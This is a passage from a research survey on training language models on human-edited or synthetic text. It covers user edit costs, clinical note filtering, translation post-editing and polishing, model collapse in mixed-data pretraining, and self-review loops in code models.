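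In a last experiment, the researchers trained three models to imitate the system's finished answers. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 88.8, but those answers began as drafts by the stronger Nemotron model, so much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Nemotron itself, trained on edited versions of its own drafts, improved from 85.0 to 88.4. This shows that answers revised by a model can be good training data. Wang and colleagues did not train a model to answer prompts by imitating the human-edited answers, and the dataset has no answers written from scratch to compare them with.

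### Learning from how much users edit

People who edit a chatbot's email before sending it are working for themselves, and how much they change is a further signal. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied how to combine it with imitation and preferences. They define the cost of a draft as:

edit cost = edits needed to turn the draft into the user's version ÷ length of the draft

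A developer can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for output that users edit little. This reward does not penalize machine phrases that users never change.

Their mathematical analysis shows when imitation falls short. It assumes that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of turning it into the ideal response. Under this and one further assumption about how people edit:

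distance of edited text from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of raw drafts from the ideal

If γ is 0.3, editing closes at least 30% of the gap. A model that imitates the edits perfectly may still have up to 70% of the gap left, however many edits it trains on. In the analysis, preference training has no such limit, provided the pairs cover enough kinds of response. The ideal here is text that users rarely edit and that stays fairly close to what the original model would write. It may be quite different from what a person would write from scratch.

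Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and another language model edited them to suit hidden preferences, such as writing in the second person. A thorough editor applied every preference, while a partial editor applied only some each time. The table shows the average edit cost when the trained models later wrote for a thorough editor.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits in training | Summaries, partial edits in training | Emails, thorough edits in training | Emails, partial edits in training |
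|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training models to imitate edited summaries cut the editing their own summaries needed by nearly half when the training edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial, as the analysis predicts. Training on preference pairs worked well for emails but badly for summaries. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may partly explain the poor results, even though the researchers cut off the repetition.

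No method was best everywhere. In the worst case, imitation fell 0.58 behind the best method and preference pairs fell 0.87 behind, while each of the two combinations fell only 0.16 behind. The switching method chose a model for each request based on the edit costs so far. The experiments used edit cost only for this, because Misra and colleagues found reinforcement learning on it too hard to implement. The evidence for combining imitation with preferences is therefore fairly good, at least with simulated users, but the case for using edit cost as a reward is still theoretical.

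### Clinical notes with information the model never had

These methods all assume that the model should have written the edited version, which is often untrue in medicine. Many clinicians now use software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined edits to 30,000 such drafts from more than 50 specialties in the United States. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that adds or changes clinical content in a way the model's input doesn't support.

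A clinician who adds a laboratory result that arrived after the visit improves the note but makes it a worse training target. The recording of the visit doesn't contain the result, so training a model to produce the edited note from the recording alone teaches it to make up plausible results.

Preference pairs would probably not solve this problem. The invented result is the difference between the two versions, so training on a pair would focus on it. Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation, not preference pairs.

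The 45% figure is approximate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed a random 20 of those and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. Because the researcher checked only 20 notes, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 33% to 52%. The calculation also leaves out any notes that the model should have flagged but didn't, so the true figure could be higher.

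### Simulated edits and how the filter works

The real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues ran their training experiments on MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. Three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted summaries of patients' stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits, changing each draft to match the content and then the style of the summary that a clinician had written.

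Nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits in a random sample reasonable, but judging single edits can't show whether the overall amount of editing is realistic. The drafts by Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 107 words, and the edited versions averaged 305. Busy clinicians may well add much less, in which case the experiment would exaggerate both the benefits and the harm of training on edits.

The filter first uses GPT-5.5 to break the changes between a draft and its edited version into small edits, each made for a single reason. Given the patient's earlier notes, GPT-5.5 then labels each edit as clinical or not, and each clinical edit as supported by those notes or not. It also labels each edit as one most clinicians would make or as a personal preference.

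The main filter undoes every unsupported clinical edit by deleting what the edit added, restoring what it removed, or putting back the draft's wording. A stricter version also undoes personal edits. GPT-5.5 then repairs any broken sentences, though skipping the repairs made little difference to the results for Qwen.

The labels are far from perfect. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time on whether an edit had support. It agreed with nurse practitioners on whether an edit was personal for 13 of 25 edits, about the same as random guessing.

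### Training on raw and filtered edits

The table gives the results for two of the models. Overlap measures how well the medical terms in a model's summary match those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and training data | Overlap with clinician's summary | Claims supported by earlier notes | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, no fine-tuning | 0.230 | 86% | 2.3 |
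| Gemma 3 4B, all edits | 0.359 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, unsupported edits undone | 0.355 | 88% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.253 | 90% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsupported edits undone | 0.371 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the records. Llama 3.1 8B's overlap also rose, from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy rating fell from 2.9 to 2.0. Undoing the unsupported edits kept 97% of the gain in overlap for Gemma and 93% for Qwen, and mostly restored faithfulness.

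Undoing 30%, 50%, 75% and then all of the unsupported edits in Qwen's training data raised the share of supported claims at each step and hardly changed overlap. A filter that misses some unsupported edits is therefore still useful. The result is also good evidence that these edits, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused most of the damage.

Percentages make the filtered models look somewhat safer than they are, because these models write longer summaries. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before fine-tuning, 280 after training on all the edits and 220 after training on the filtered ones. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a summary from the filtered model contains more than twice as many unsupported claims as one from the original model, and a summary from the model trained on all the edits contains about six times as many.

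Nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 patients without knowing which model had written them. In 8 cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on filtered edits did better than the original in 3 cases, worse in 1 and about equally well in 6. The model trained on more strictly filtered edits did better than the original in 5 cases and worse in 4.

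GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and filtered them, which may have made the filter look better than it would on real edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead, the share of supported claims recovered to 85% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen, just below the original models in one case and well below in the other. Some claims may also have seemed unsupported because MIMIC-III doesn't necessarily hold everything the clinicians had seen.

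All three models also became less faithful, on all three measures, when trained on summaries the clinicians wrote from scratch. The cause is the information that the clinician had and the model lacked, not the machine draft. For this task, a dataset of purely human notes would need filtering too.

However, every edit the filter undoes restores the draft's words, including any machine artifacts the editor had removed. The stricter filter also treats personal style as noise, and GPT-5.5 had labelled about 30% of all edits as personal. In the study of personal letters, edits like these helped make people's texts differ from one another. Jeong and colleagues did not measure variety, so how much of it the filter removes is unknown.

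### Edits that a newer model has overtaken

An edit can also become a poor target because the model improves. Imitating Amazon's old English–Hindi post-edits did little to improve a newer model that already translated better in most respects. Dhaipule and colleagues found that DPO didn't help either. The share of translations that passed every quality check fell by 0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between test runs. DPO only compares the edited version with the raw one, so it may push the model towards the edited version even when the model's own translation is better than both.

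The post-edits still held useful information about style. To extract it, Dhaipule and colleagues designed a training objective with three parts. The first tends to make both old versions less likely, the raw one more than the edited one. The second penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and the third limits how far its prediction for each next token can drift. With all three parts, the share passing every check rose by 14.9 points. Each part alone changed it by less than one point, and the first two together raised it by 7.4.

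Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar improvement of 13.8 points. Most of the improvement was in style and fluency, while the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points.

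## Polishing reference translations before training on them

Most of the fine-tuning studies so far measured the quality of a model's answers, not whether a particular habit in the training text reappeared in them. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for one habit, overly literal translation, in both the training text and the models' output. In its experiment, GPT-4 revised human translations before other models trained on them, reversing the usual order of post-editing.

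### Over-literal phrasing in models and in their training data

Li and colleagues use "translationese" more narrowly than most researchers, to mean translation so literal that it sounds unnatural to native speakers. A phrase can be too literal, such as "gain more quality of life" for the German "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen", where an English writer would say "improve the quality of life". Sentence structure can be too literal as well, as in "This is not acceptable, finds the Italian government", which keeps the German word order.

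Three professional translators marked such passages in translations of 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Nine combinations of model and prompt had produced the translations, and the annotators did not know which was which. The researchers scored each document as follows and averaged the three annotators' results:

translationese span ratio = length of the marked passages ÷ length of the translation

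They counted a document as clearly unnatural if its ratio was above 0.2. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones were above this threshold. For English–Chinese translation with a plain prompt, the share ranged from 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, to 76% for Mistral-7B, a general chat model.

The annotators also checked a sample of the data used to train ALMA, which comes from WMT test sets and a similar benchmark. More than a fifth of the text was over-literal in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones. Since these are reference translations, much of the literalness probably comes from human translators. The training data also covers Czech, so it may include the post-edited reference from WMT 2020.

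Asking GPT-4 for a natural style while it translated gave mixed results. In one comparison, the share of unnatural documents rose from 50% to 53%. In another, having GPT-4 polish its own finished translation with the same style requirements lowered the share from 43% to 25%. The two methods differ less in average span ratio. For English–Chinese, the ratio was 0.20 with the plain prompt, 0.17 with the style prompt and 0.14 after polishing, so the style prompt achieved half of the improvement. These averages are close to the 0.2 cut-off, so a small change can move many documents across it.

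### Training on original and polished references

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 31,621 sentence pairs, a tenth of which they held out to monitor training. They prepared three versions of the target translations. The first was the original references. For the second, GPT-4 saw each source sentence with its reference and polished the reference to be fluent, accurate and typical of the target language. For the third, GPT-4 translated the source sentences without seeing the references.

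Their main automatic measure of naturalness was the perplexity of the trained models' translations under the original Llama 3.1 8B, which did not see the source text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 14 means Llama was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Perplexity tended to be higher for translations in which the annotators had marked more passages, especially in Chinese. The translators also ranked the three models' outputs, with 1 as the most natural, and a trained metric estimated translation quality without a reference. The table shows the results for Llama.

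| Measure | Original references | GPT-4's own translations | Polished references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, English–Chinese documents | 13.8 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Perplexity, German–English documents | 15.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Perplexity, English–Chinese sentences | 103.3 | 104.9 | 90.0 |
| Perplexity, German–English sentences | 84.2 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| Average human rank, English–Chinese | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
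| Average human rank, German–English | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Estimated quality, English–Chinese | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Estimated quality, German–English | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |

The model trained on polished references produced the most natural translations by every measure in the table. Qwen's perplexity fell by similar amounts. Li and colleagues also measured lexical density and length differences, as Toral did for post-edited text. Polishing improved both in nearly every comparison. It also lowered perplexity and raised estimated quality for translation from English into Czech, German, Icelandic and Russian.

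Training on GPT-4's own translations raised estimated quality as much as training on the polished references did, by 1.1 points averaged over both base models and both directions. The advantage of polishing was in naturalness, though the human judges thought that training on GPT-4's translations also made the German–English output somewhat more natural.

One German sentence describes amplifiers that "warten mit einer Authentizität auf", meaning they offer authenticity. The model trained on the original references mistranslated this as "wait with an authenticity". The model trained on GPT-4's translations wrote "offer an authenticity", which is correct but stiff. The model trained on polished references wrote "deliver a level of authenticity".

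### Why polishing helped more than translating

Li and colleagues argue that language models learn natural phrasing in pretraining, but that fine-tuning on literal references then trains them to translate word by word. On this account, GPT-4 has the same bias when it translates, so models trained on its translations pick up the bias too. Polishing is a different task, so GPT-4 can use the natural phrasing it learned in pretraining.

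The three training sets don't isolate that explanation. The polishing prompt asked for typical target-language style, while the prompt for GPT-4's own translations apparently asked only for a translation. GPT-4 also had a human translation to work from only when it was polishing. Two further training sets would help separate these causes: one that GPT-4 translated with the style prompt, and one in which it polished its own translations.

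A filtering experiment that added no text by GPT-4 gives the account some support. The researchers left out the original references with the highest perplexity before training Llama. Leaving out up to 40% made the model's translations more natural, and leaving out 20% also improved their estimated quality. Removing too many made both worse. Literal references therefore seem to cause some of the problem, although the researchers used perplexity both to select the references and to measure the improvement.

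Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the only cause. For *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) collected 600 subtitle lines that a machine had translated awkwardly and wrote an idiomatic alternative to each. The machine had translated "Poor little thing", for example, as "Stackars lilla sak", although "sak" refers to objects, not people. The researchers then checked which version 16 small and mid-sized models assigned a higher probability per token.

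Eight of these were base models without instruction tuning. On average, they preferred the idiomatic version in 51% of pairs when they were given only the Swedish, and in 39% when they were also given the English line and an instruction to translate it. The averages for the eight instruction-tuned models were the same after rounding. The English source therefore makes models more likely to prefer literal phrasing, as Li and colleagues suggest, but this happens without instruction tuning too. Even without the source, the base models had no clear preference for idiomatic Swedish.

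One likely reason is that pretraining data contains many translations. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English text machine-translated from 24 languages and compared them with models trained on text originally written in English. With up to 1 GB of training text, every model trained on translations was worse at predicting original English. The best of them scored 74.4% on a grammar test, and the model trained on original English scored 75.4%.

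The damage also varied with the source language. Among models trained on a full gigabyte of text, those trained on translations from languages with syntax closer to English did better on the grammar test (a correlation of 0.61). Better machine translation was associated with lower perplexity but not with better grammar scores. So correcting mistranslations in such data might make a model better at predicting English in general without removing the source language's grammatical influence. Nobody edited these translations, so the experiment can't show whether editing would have removed that influence.

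### What lower perplexity can hide

Perplexity is hard to interpret as a measure of naturalness when the reviser is a machine. AI detectors often treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, so GPT-4 could have lowered perplexity by making the references more machine-like. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on GPT-4's own, entirely machine-written translations didn't consistently lower perplexity, and human judges also preferred the results of polishing. But Li and colleagues did not measure variety across many translations, which would reveal phrases GPT-4 overuses.

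Polishing can lower perplexity without reducing variety. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 27B rewrite machine-translated chatbot prompts in 12 languages. When they asked for more natural prompts, perplexity fell from 15.3 to 14.1, and the share of distinct word sequences rose from 0.88 to 0.90. When they asked Gemma to make the prompts harder as well, perplexity fell to 3.1, but the share of distinct sequences fell to 0.77 because many of the new prompts followed similar templates. Those prompts were also almost five times as long as the originals, and longer texts are usually easier to predict, so their much lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean they were more natural.

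Gemma then answered each set of prompts, and Mora and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set of results. Making the prompts more natural changed the model's scores on four benchmarks by less than one point. But an AI judge preferred the creative writing of the model trained with polished prompts 63.8% of the time over that of the model trained with unpolished ones. Small revisions to prompts can therefore affect a model's style, in this case by changing the answers Gemma wrote.

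Li and colleagues also compared polishing the training data with polishing the finished output. They had GPT-4 revise translations by a model trained on the original references. This lowered perplexity, but less than training on polished references did. They take this as further evidence that unnatural phrasing comes mainly from supervised training, though the doubts about perplexity apply here too.

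There are other possible explanations. GPT-4 revised a small model's translations in one case and human references in the other, and it may have kept more awkward phrasing when the draft was worse. Llama also judged the results, and it could have favoured text from a fine-tuned Llama over text revised by GPT-4. The researchers report no human ranking for this comparison. Polishing the training data has a practical advantage, because a developer does it once instead of revising every translation.

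### Would human editors have the same effect?

The experiment shows that revising training text can change how a model writes. It is weak evidence about human post-editors, because GPT-4 was told to make the text more natural, while post-editors are usually told to keep as much of the machine output as they can.

People may also change human references much less than a model does. In the study of ways to produce WMT translations, Liu and colleagues had professional linguists and a Gemini-based system each revise the same English–German human translations. The linguists changed far less, with a BLEU score of 95 between the original and revised versions, compared with 72 for the system. They reduced the average error score from 3.79 to 3.53, while the system reduced it to 2.76. But when the drafts were the best machine translations, the linguists lowered the error score from 3.30 to 2.98, and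 the system slightly raised it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human translations because the phrasing is familiar. A human editor given Li and colleagues' references might therefore have left much of the literal phrasing in place.

Different instructions can produce much heavier revision. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, had linguists paraphrase English–German references "as much as possible". The researchers then built two translation systems, choosing the design that scored best against ordinary references for the first and the design that scored best against the paraphrases for the second. Professional linguists rated the second system's translations 4.72 out of 6 for quality, compared with 4.27 for the first, and found them more fluent in 64% of comparisons, against 27% for the first.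 But the second system scored 5 BLEU points lower against the ordinary references. The researchers used the paraphrases to choose a design, not to train the systems, so this is only indirect evidence about training data.

Berger and colleagues found that training a model to imitate human post-edits also makes it assign higher probability to the raw drafts. The model never sees these drafts, but they share most of their wording with the post-edits. Before this training, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the raw draft in 57.8% of English–German test pairs and 59.5% of English–Russian ones. Afterward, the figures were 61.7% and 57.2%, and neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. Adding preference training raised the figures to 69.3% and 68.4%.

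None of these studies trained the same translation model on human post-edits and on from-scratch translations of the same sources. The nearest comparison is in *Towards a Better Understanding of Statistical Post-Edition Usefulness* (Potet, Besacier and colleagues, 2012), which trained a statistical system to correct another system's output. Training it on human post-edits gave slightly better translations than training it on professional reference translations. But a correction system needs to learn which parts of a draft to change, so it benefits when post-edits stay close to their drafts. A model that translates on its own could learn the drafts' phrasing from those same post-edits.

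Such a test would need more data than DivEMT has, but not a web-sized collection. Li and colleagues changed their models' style with about 32,000 sentence pairs across two translation directions.

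## Pretraining on mixtures of human and synthetic text

Editing enough text by hand to pretrain a model would be very expensive, and no published pretraining study appears to compare raw machine text, human-edited versions of it, and text that people wrote from scratch. Researchers have instead mixed human text with synthetic (model-generated) text, had machines edit human text, and filtered machine text without changing it.

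Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to model collapse by training each model on the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it. *Context Collapse* (2026), which summarises this research, also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

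Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, call the exact minimum share of human data an open question and derive a new bound for it. The minimum probably depends on the text. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned small models over 20 generations, adding a mixture of synthetic and new human text each time. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. They fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and the drop was about the same at any share from a half upwards. Quality and variety fell much less on tweets by senators.

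According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the proposed remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labelled data. A developer who scrapes post-edited text from the web usually meets none of these conditions. It also isn't clear how much of an edited text should count as human.

### What happens as the synthetic share grows

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 50-billion-token mixtures of human and synthetic text. The human text came from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books and papers. The synthetic text came from Cosmopedia, which Mixtral 8x7B wrote from prompts. No model trained on its own output, so any damage came from a single generation of synthetic text.

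The models were GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and a version of OLMo with 237 million. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity (lower is better) on three kinds of human text, and both models' average scores on multiple-choice and similar tests.

| Synthetic share | Wikipedia | arXiv papers | European Parliament | GPT-2 test average | OLMo test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 41.7% | 33.7% |
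| 25% | 25.9 | 21.9 | 35.0 | 40.7% | 33.6% |
| 50% | 27.6 | 22.5 | 42.0 | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 30.7 | 24.4 | 56.3 | 41.2% | 32.8% |
| 100% | 46.1 | 35.6 | 129.8 | 40.3% | 32.7% |

Raising the synthetic share from 0% to 75% increased perplexity on Wikipedia by 26%. Replacing the remaining 25% of human text with synthetic text increased it by another 50%, so even a minority of human text prevented much of the damage.

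The test scores fell by only 1.4 points for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OLMo. OLMo's score on each test has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, so its drop could be due to chance. On a set of easy science questions, both models scored highest after training on synthetic text alone. A developer who looked only at such tests could easily miss the change in how well the models predict human writing. Training loss would be even more misleading, because it fell as the synthetic share rose, since synthetic text is easier to predict.

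Machine artifacts probably don't explain all of the rise in perplexity. The parliamentary debates are in many European languages, while Cosmopedia is mostly English, so a model trained only on Cosmopedia has seen little text like them. A fairer test would compare human and machine text on the same subjects and in the same languages and genres, but Zhu and colleagues didn't have such a pair of datasets.

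### Why choosing better synthetic text didn't help

Zhu and colleagues also compared the texts themselves, using Llama 3 8B to calculate the perplexity of each one. Human texts ranged from close to 1 to over 100, with a long tail of texts that the model predicted poorly. Nearly all the synthetic texts were below 14. The synthetic text also used some two-word sequences much more often than the human text did, and was concentrated on fewer words and sequences.

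The researchers then tried to correct this by measuring which words and word sequences were typical of the human text, picking the synthetic texts that matched best, and training OLMo on those. The results were about the same as with unselected synthetic text. Selection can only make patterns more common if the generator already produces them, while a human editor can, at least in principle, add missing ones. This is one reason to expect more from editing than from filtering.

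Synthetic text does less harm when it starts from a human document. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), models trained with large data budgets on one third rephrased web text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrasing keeps much of the source's content, even though a machine chooses the words. Rephrasing is already common. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions one project that rephrased two trillion tokens.

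*Recycling the Web* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. It compares models trained on original web text, machine-rewritten web text, or both. At all three scales tested, rewritten text alone did worse than the best original text, while mixtures of the two could beat the original text alone. But a machine rewrote human documents in this study, which is the reverse of human post-editing.

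### Post-editing in reverse

Zhu and colleagues reverse the roles too, but their machine changes much less. They call their method token-level editing. Llama 3 8B reads a human text and calculates the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The rule is then:

new token = the original token, if its probability is below 0.99; otherwise, a token drawn from the model's eight most likely choices

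The method replaces only the tokens that the model can predict almost perfectly, on the reasoning that a model learns little from training on them. In one example, an instruction to "count unique words" becomes "calculate unique words". The model processes each text once and never generates a whole sentence, so the result is still mostly human text.

The gains were small. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained from scratch on 6 billion tokens, averaged 33.1% on eight tests with edited text and 32.8% with the original. In further pretraining on biomedical text, the same model averaged 40.9% with edited text and 38.8% without. But in a separate comparison of thresholds, apparently with the same model, the 0.99 threshold averaged 38.7%, so the improvement may be within the normal variation between runs.

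The two-point gain in test scores is also doubtful because the method should have changed very few tokens. If the original token has a probability of at least 0.99 and the replacement is drawn from the model's own probabilities, the draw will return the original token at least 99 times in 100. In the biomedical data, 27% of tokens had a probability of 0.9 or more, so at most 27% could have reached 0.99, and the method should have changed fewer than 3 tokens in every 1,000.

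In a more drastic edit from the threshold comparison, the researchers replaced tokens to which Llama assigned a probability of 0.1 or less. These tokens made up about a third of the biomedical text, and replacing them lowered the average to 35.7%. The drop suggests that a model benefits from the unusual words in human writing, although replacing a third of any text might well do damage.

### Why the error stays bounded

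Zhu and colleagues support their method with a proof for a much simpler model, linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of several inputs to noisy data. The human data contains T points with d inputs each, and the noise has variance σ². In the usual collapse setting, each generation fits the data, generates new values from the fit with fresh noise, and passes only those to the next generation. The errors add up:

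test error after n generations = n × σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

Under editing, each generation replaces the values of only some points and leaves the rest alone. The proof also assumes that no point is edited more than once. Fresh noise therefore enters each point at most once after the original measurement, however many generations follow. The researchers conclude that:

test error with editing ≤ 2σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

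With 10 inputs, 111 points and a noise variance of 1, each generation in the collapse setting adds 0.1 to the error. After 20 generations the error is 2.0, while the bound with editing is 0.2.

One step of the published derivation omits a term that isn't zero in general, so the factor of 2 is uncertain. The broader conclusion, that the error can't keep growing, doesn't depend on that step. If each point can be edited only once, the data stops changing after every point has been edited. Real web text has no such limit, since one model can revise a page and another can revise it again later.

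The implications for post-editing are mostly discouraging. The method works because it starts from human text and changes little, so the original's varied vocabulary and rare constructions survive. Post-editors also usually change little, but they start from a machine draft, so by the same reasoning the draft's narrow coverage survives. The proof gives no reason to think that light human edits would restore what the draft lacks.

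### A theory of corrected machine text

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, offer a theory with the roles the right way round. A model generates data, something corrects it, and the next model trains on the corrected data together with the original real data. They define a correction of strength γ by mixing two distributions:

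corrected distribution = (model's distribution + γ × best achievable distribution) ÷ (1 + γ)

The best achievable distribution is the one closest to real data that a model of this kind can produce. Correction of strength γ moves the frequency of any word a fraction γ ÷ (1 + γ) of the way from its uncorrected value to its value in that distribution. The fraction is 0 when γ = 0 and one half when γ = 1, and it approaches 1 as γ grows.

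Their theorem gives a condition under which the loop stays close to the best model. It assumes that training starts close to that model and that the learning problem is well behaved. In the simplest case, where the model could match real data perfectly, the condition works out as:

synthetic data ÷ real data < 1 ÷ (2 − share of the gap closed)

Without correction, the loop is guaranteed to be stable only while there is less than half as much synthetic data as real data. If editors close 30% of the gap, the limit rises to 59%, and if they close all of it, to 100%. Loops beyond the limit may still be stable, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for stability. Under the same theorem, stronger correction also makes the loop settle faster.

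Gillman and colleagues tested the correction of synthetic data on a model that generates human movements. A physics simulator corrected physically impossible movements. Over 50 generations, training with corrected movements avoided collapse even with as much synthetic data as real data, while training without correction collapsed. They used a simulator because they considered manual correction too slow for datasets of realistic size.

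The theory assumes that correction closes the same share of the gap for everything, which doesn't fit human editors well. They fix word order more readily than they widen vocabulary, and Jo and Raghavan found that the share also depends on what editors are paid to aim for. An average of 30% could mean that editors correct nearly all errors but barely change the frequencies that matter most in pretraining.

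### Using a detector to resample the training data

A developer who can't tell human from synthetic text could use a detector to choose which texts to use more often. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested this in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, another small model. They fine-tuned both on Wikipedia articles over ten generations, so their results concern fine-tuning, not pretraining.

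When the models trained only on synthetic text after the first generation, the form of the collapse depended on how the researchers sampled words. When sampling favoured likely words, the variety score of GPT-2's output fell from 88 to 25, compared with 89 for human text. Without that preference, the score rose from 95 to almost 100, but the text became incoherent. People reviewing single texts would notice the incoherence but tend to miss repetition across documents, so they would stop only the collapse into incoherence.

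The researchers then added human text and trained a detector to estimate the probability q that a text is machine-written. It was 95% accurate on text like its training data and 86% on text from new sources. They drew the next training set at random, with the chance of picking each text proportional to:

weight = (1 − q)^b

Here b is at least 1, and a larger value favours human-looking text more strongly. The researchers drew one and a half times as many texts as they had, so some appeared more than once, up to ten times.

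With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the final models had lower perplexity than models trained on all of the text. The difference was 26% for GPT-2 in its worst sampling setting and 1.5% to 4.5% in the other three cases. Resampling also beat training on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

Drayson and colleagues included no human-edited text, which could cause problems for their resampling method. Suppose b is 2 and editing lowers a text's q from 0.9 to 0.5. Its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so the developer becomes 25 times as likely to pick it. That would help if editing had made the text much more like human writing, but editing can lower a detector's score without restoring human frequencies, and resampling would then multiply whatever machine phrasing remains. Their detector was trained on the same dataset as the MAGE classifier, which did worse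 on expert-edited text.

### Code review without a reviewer

Software developers usually review code before adding it to a shared project. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) asked whether review can protect code models that train on their own output. They compared no review, "human-style" review and review by the model itself. The "human-style" review used fixed automatic checks instead of people. These checks don't depend on the model, and they test whether a program compiles, or whether it is at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive. The researchers consider them a stand-in for human review because the standard stays the same when the model gets worse.

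For AI review, the model generated 20,000 programs and kept the quarter it found most predictable or rated highest. In every condition, the next model trained on 5,000 selected programs, and the process ran for five rounds. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. For each kind of review, it gives the version that scored highest.

| Model | Before the loop | No review | "Human-style" checks | AI review |
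|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point. AI review gave the best result for three of the four models, but on MBPP+, another set of programming problems, training without review gave the best result for two. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires checks from outside the model. However, the outside checks they used weren't enough to keep training stable, and their results don't show that such checks work better than AI review. AI review was also much more selective, keeping 25% of programs, while about 90% of Qwen's programs passed the compile check in the last round.

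The researchers worry that AI review may end up approving whatever the model writes. They prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, training with review is identical to training without it. They also report that one AI reviewer's scores rose while the programs it scored became less correct. A post-editor who accepts every fluent draft would likewise leave the training data unchanged.

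Adding 5% fresh, verified outside examples to the loop did not prevent the decline either. One model kept 18% of its original score with them and 25% without them. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that a small amount of outside data may not be enough.

All of these checks accept or reject whole programs, so they provide little evidence about the effect of an editor who repairs a program or adds an approach that the model would never have generated.

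### Drift and selection

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) studies the loop with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They are much simpler than current language models, but their long-run behaviour can be worked out exactly.

Riis calls the accidental loss of rare forms drift. If a word has frequency p and a model generates M words, then:

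probability that the word doesn't appear = (1 − p)^M

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 30% chance of being absent from a batch of 120,000. If the next model trains only on that batch, the word is lost permanently. Rare words disappear through random variation in sampling, even though their expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. Phrases can disappear in the same way even when each of their words survives, and the text becomes more generic.

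Selection is the effect of choosing what to publish. When publication only reflects what is already typical, the text loses its longer-range structure until looking further ahead no longer changes what a model writes. Some of that structure can last if publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty. In a demonstration with Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, however, filtering out continuations that would soon lead to a dead end made the text more repetitive.

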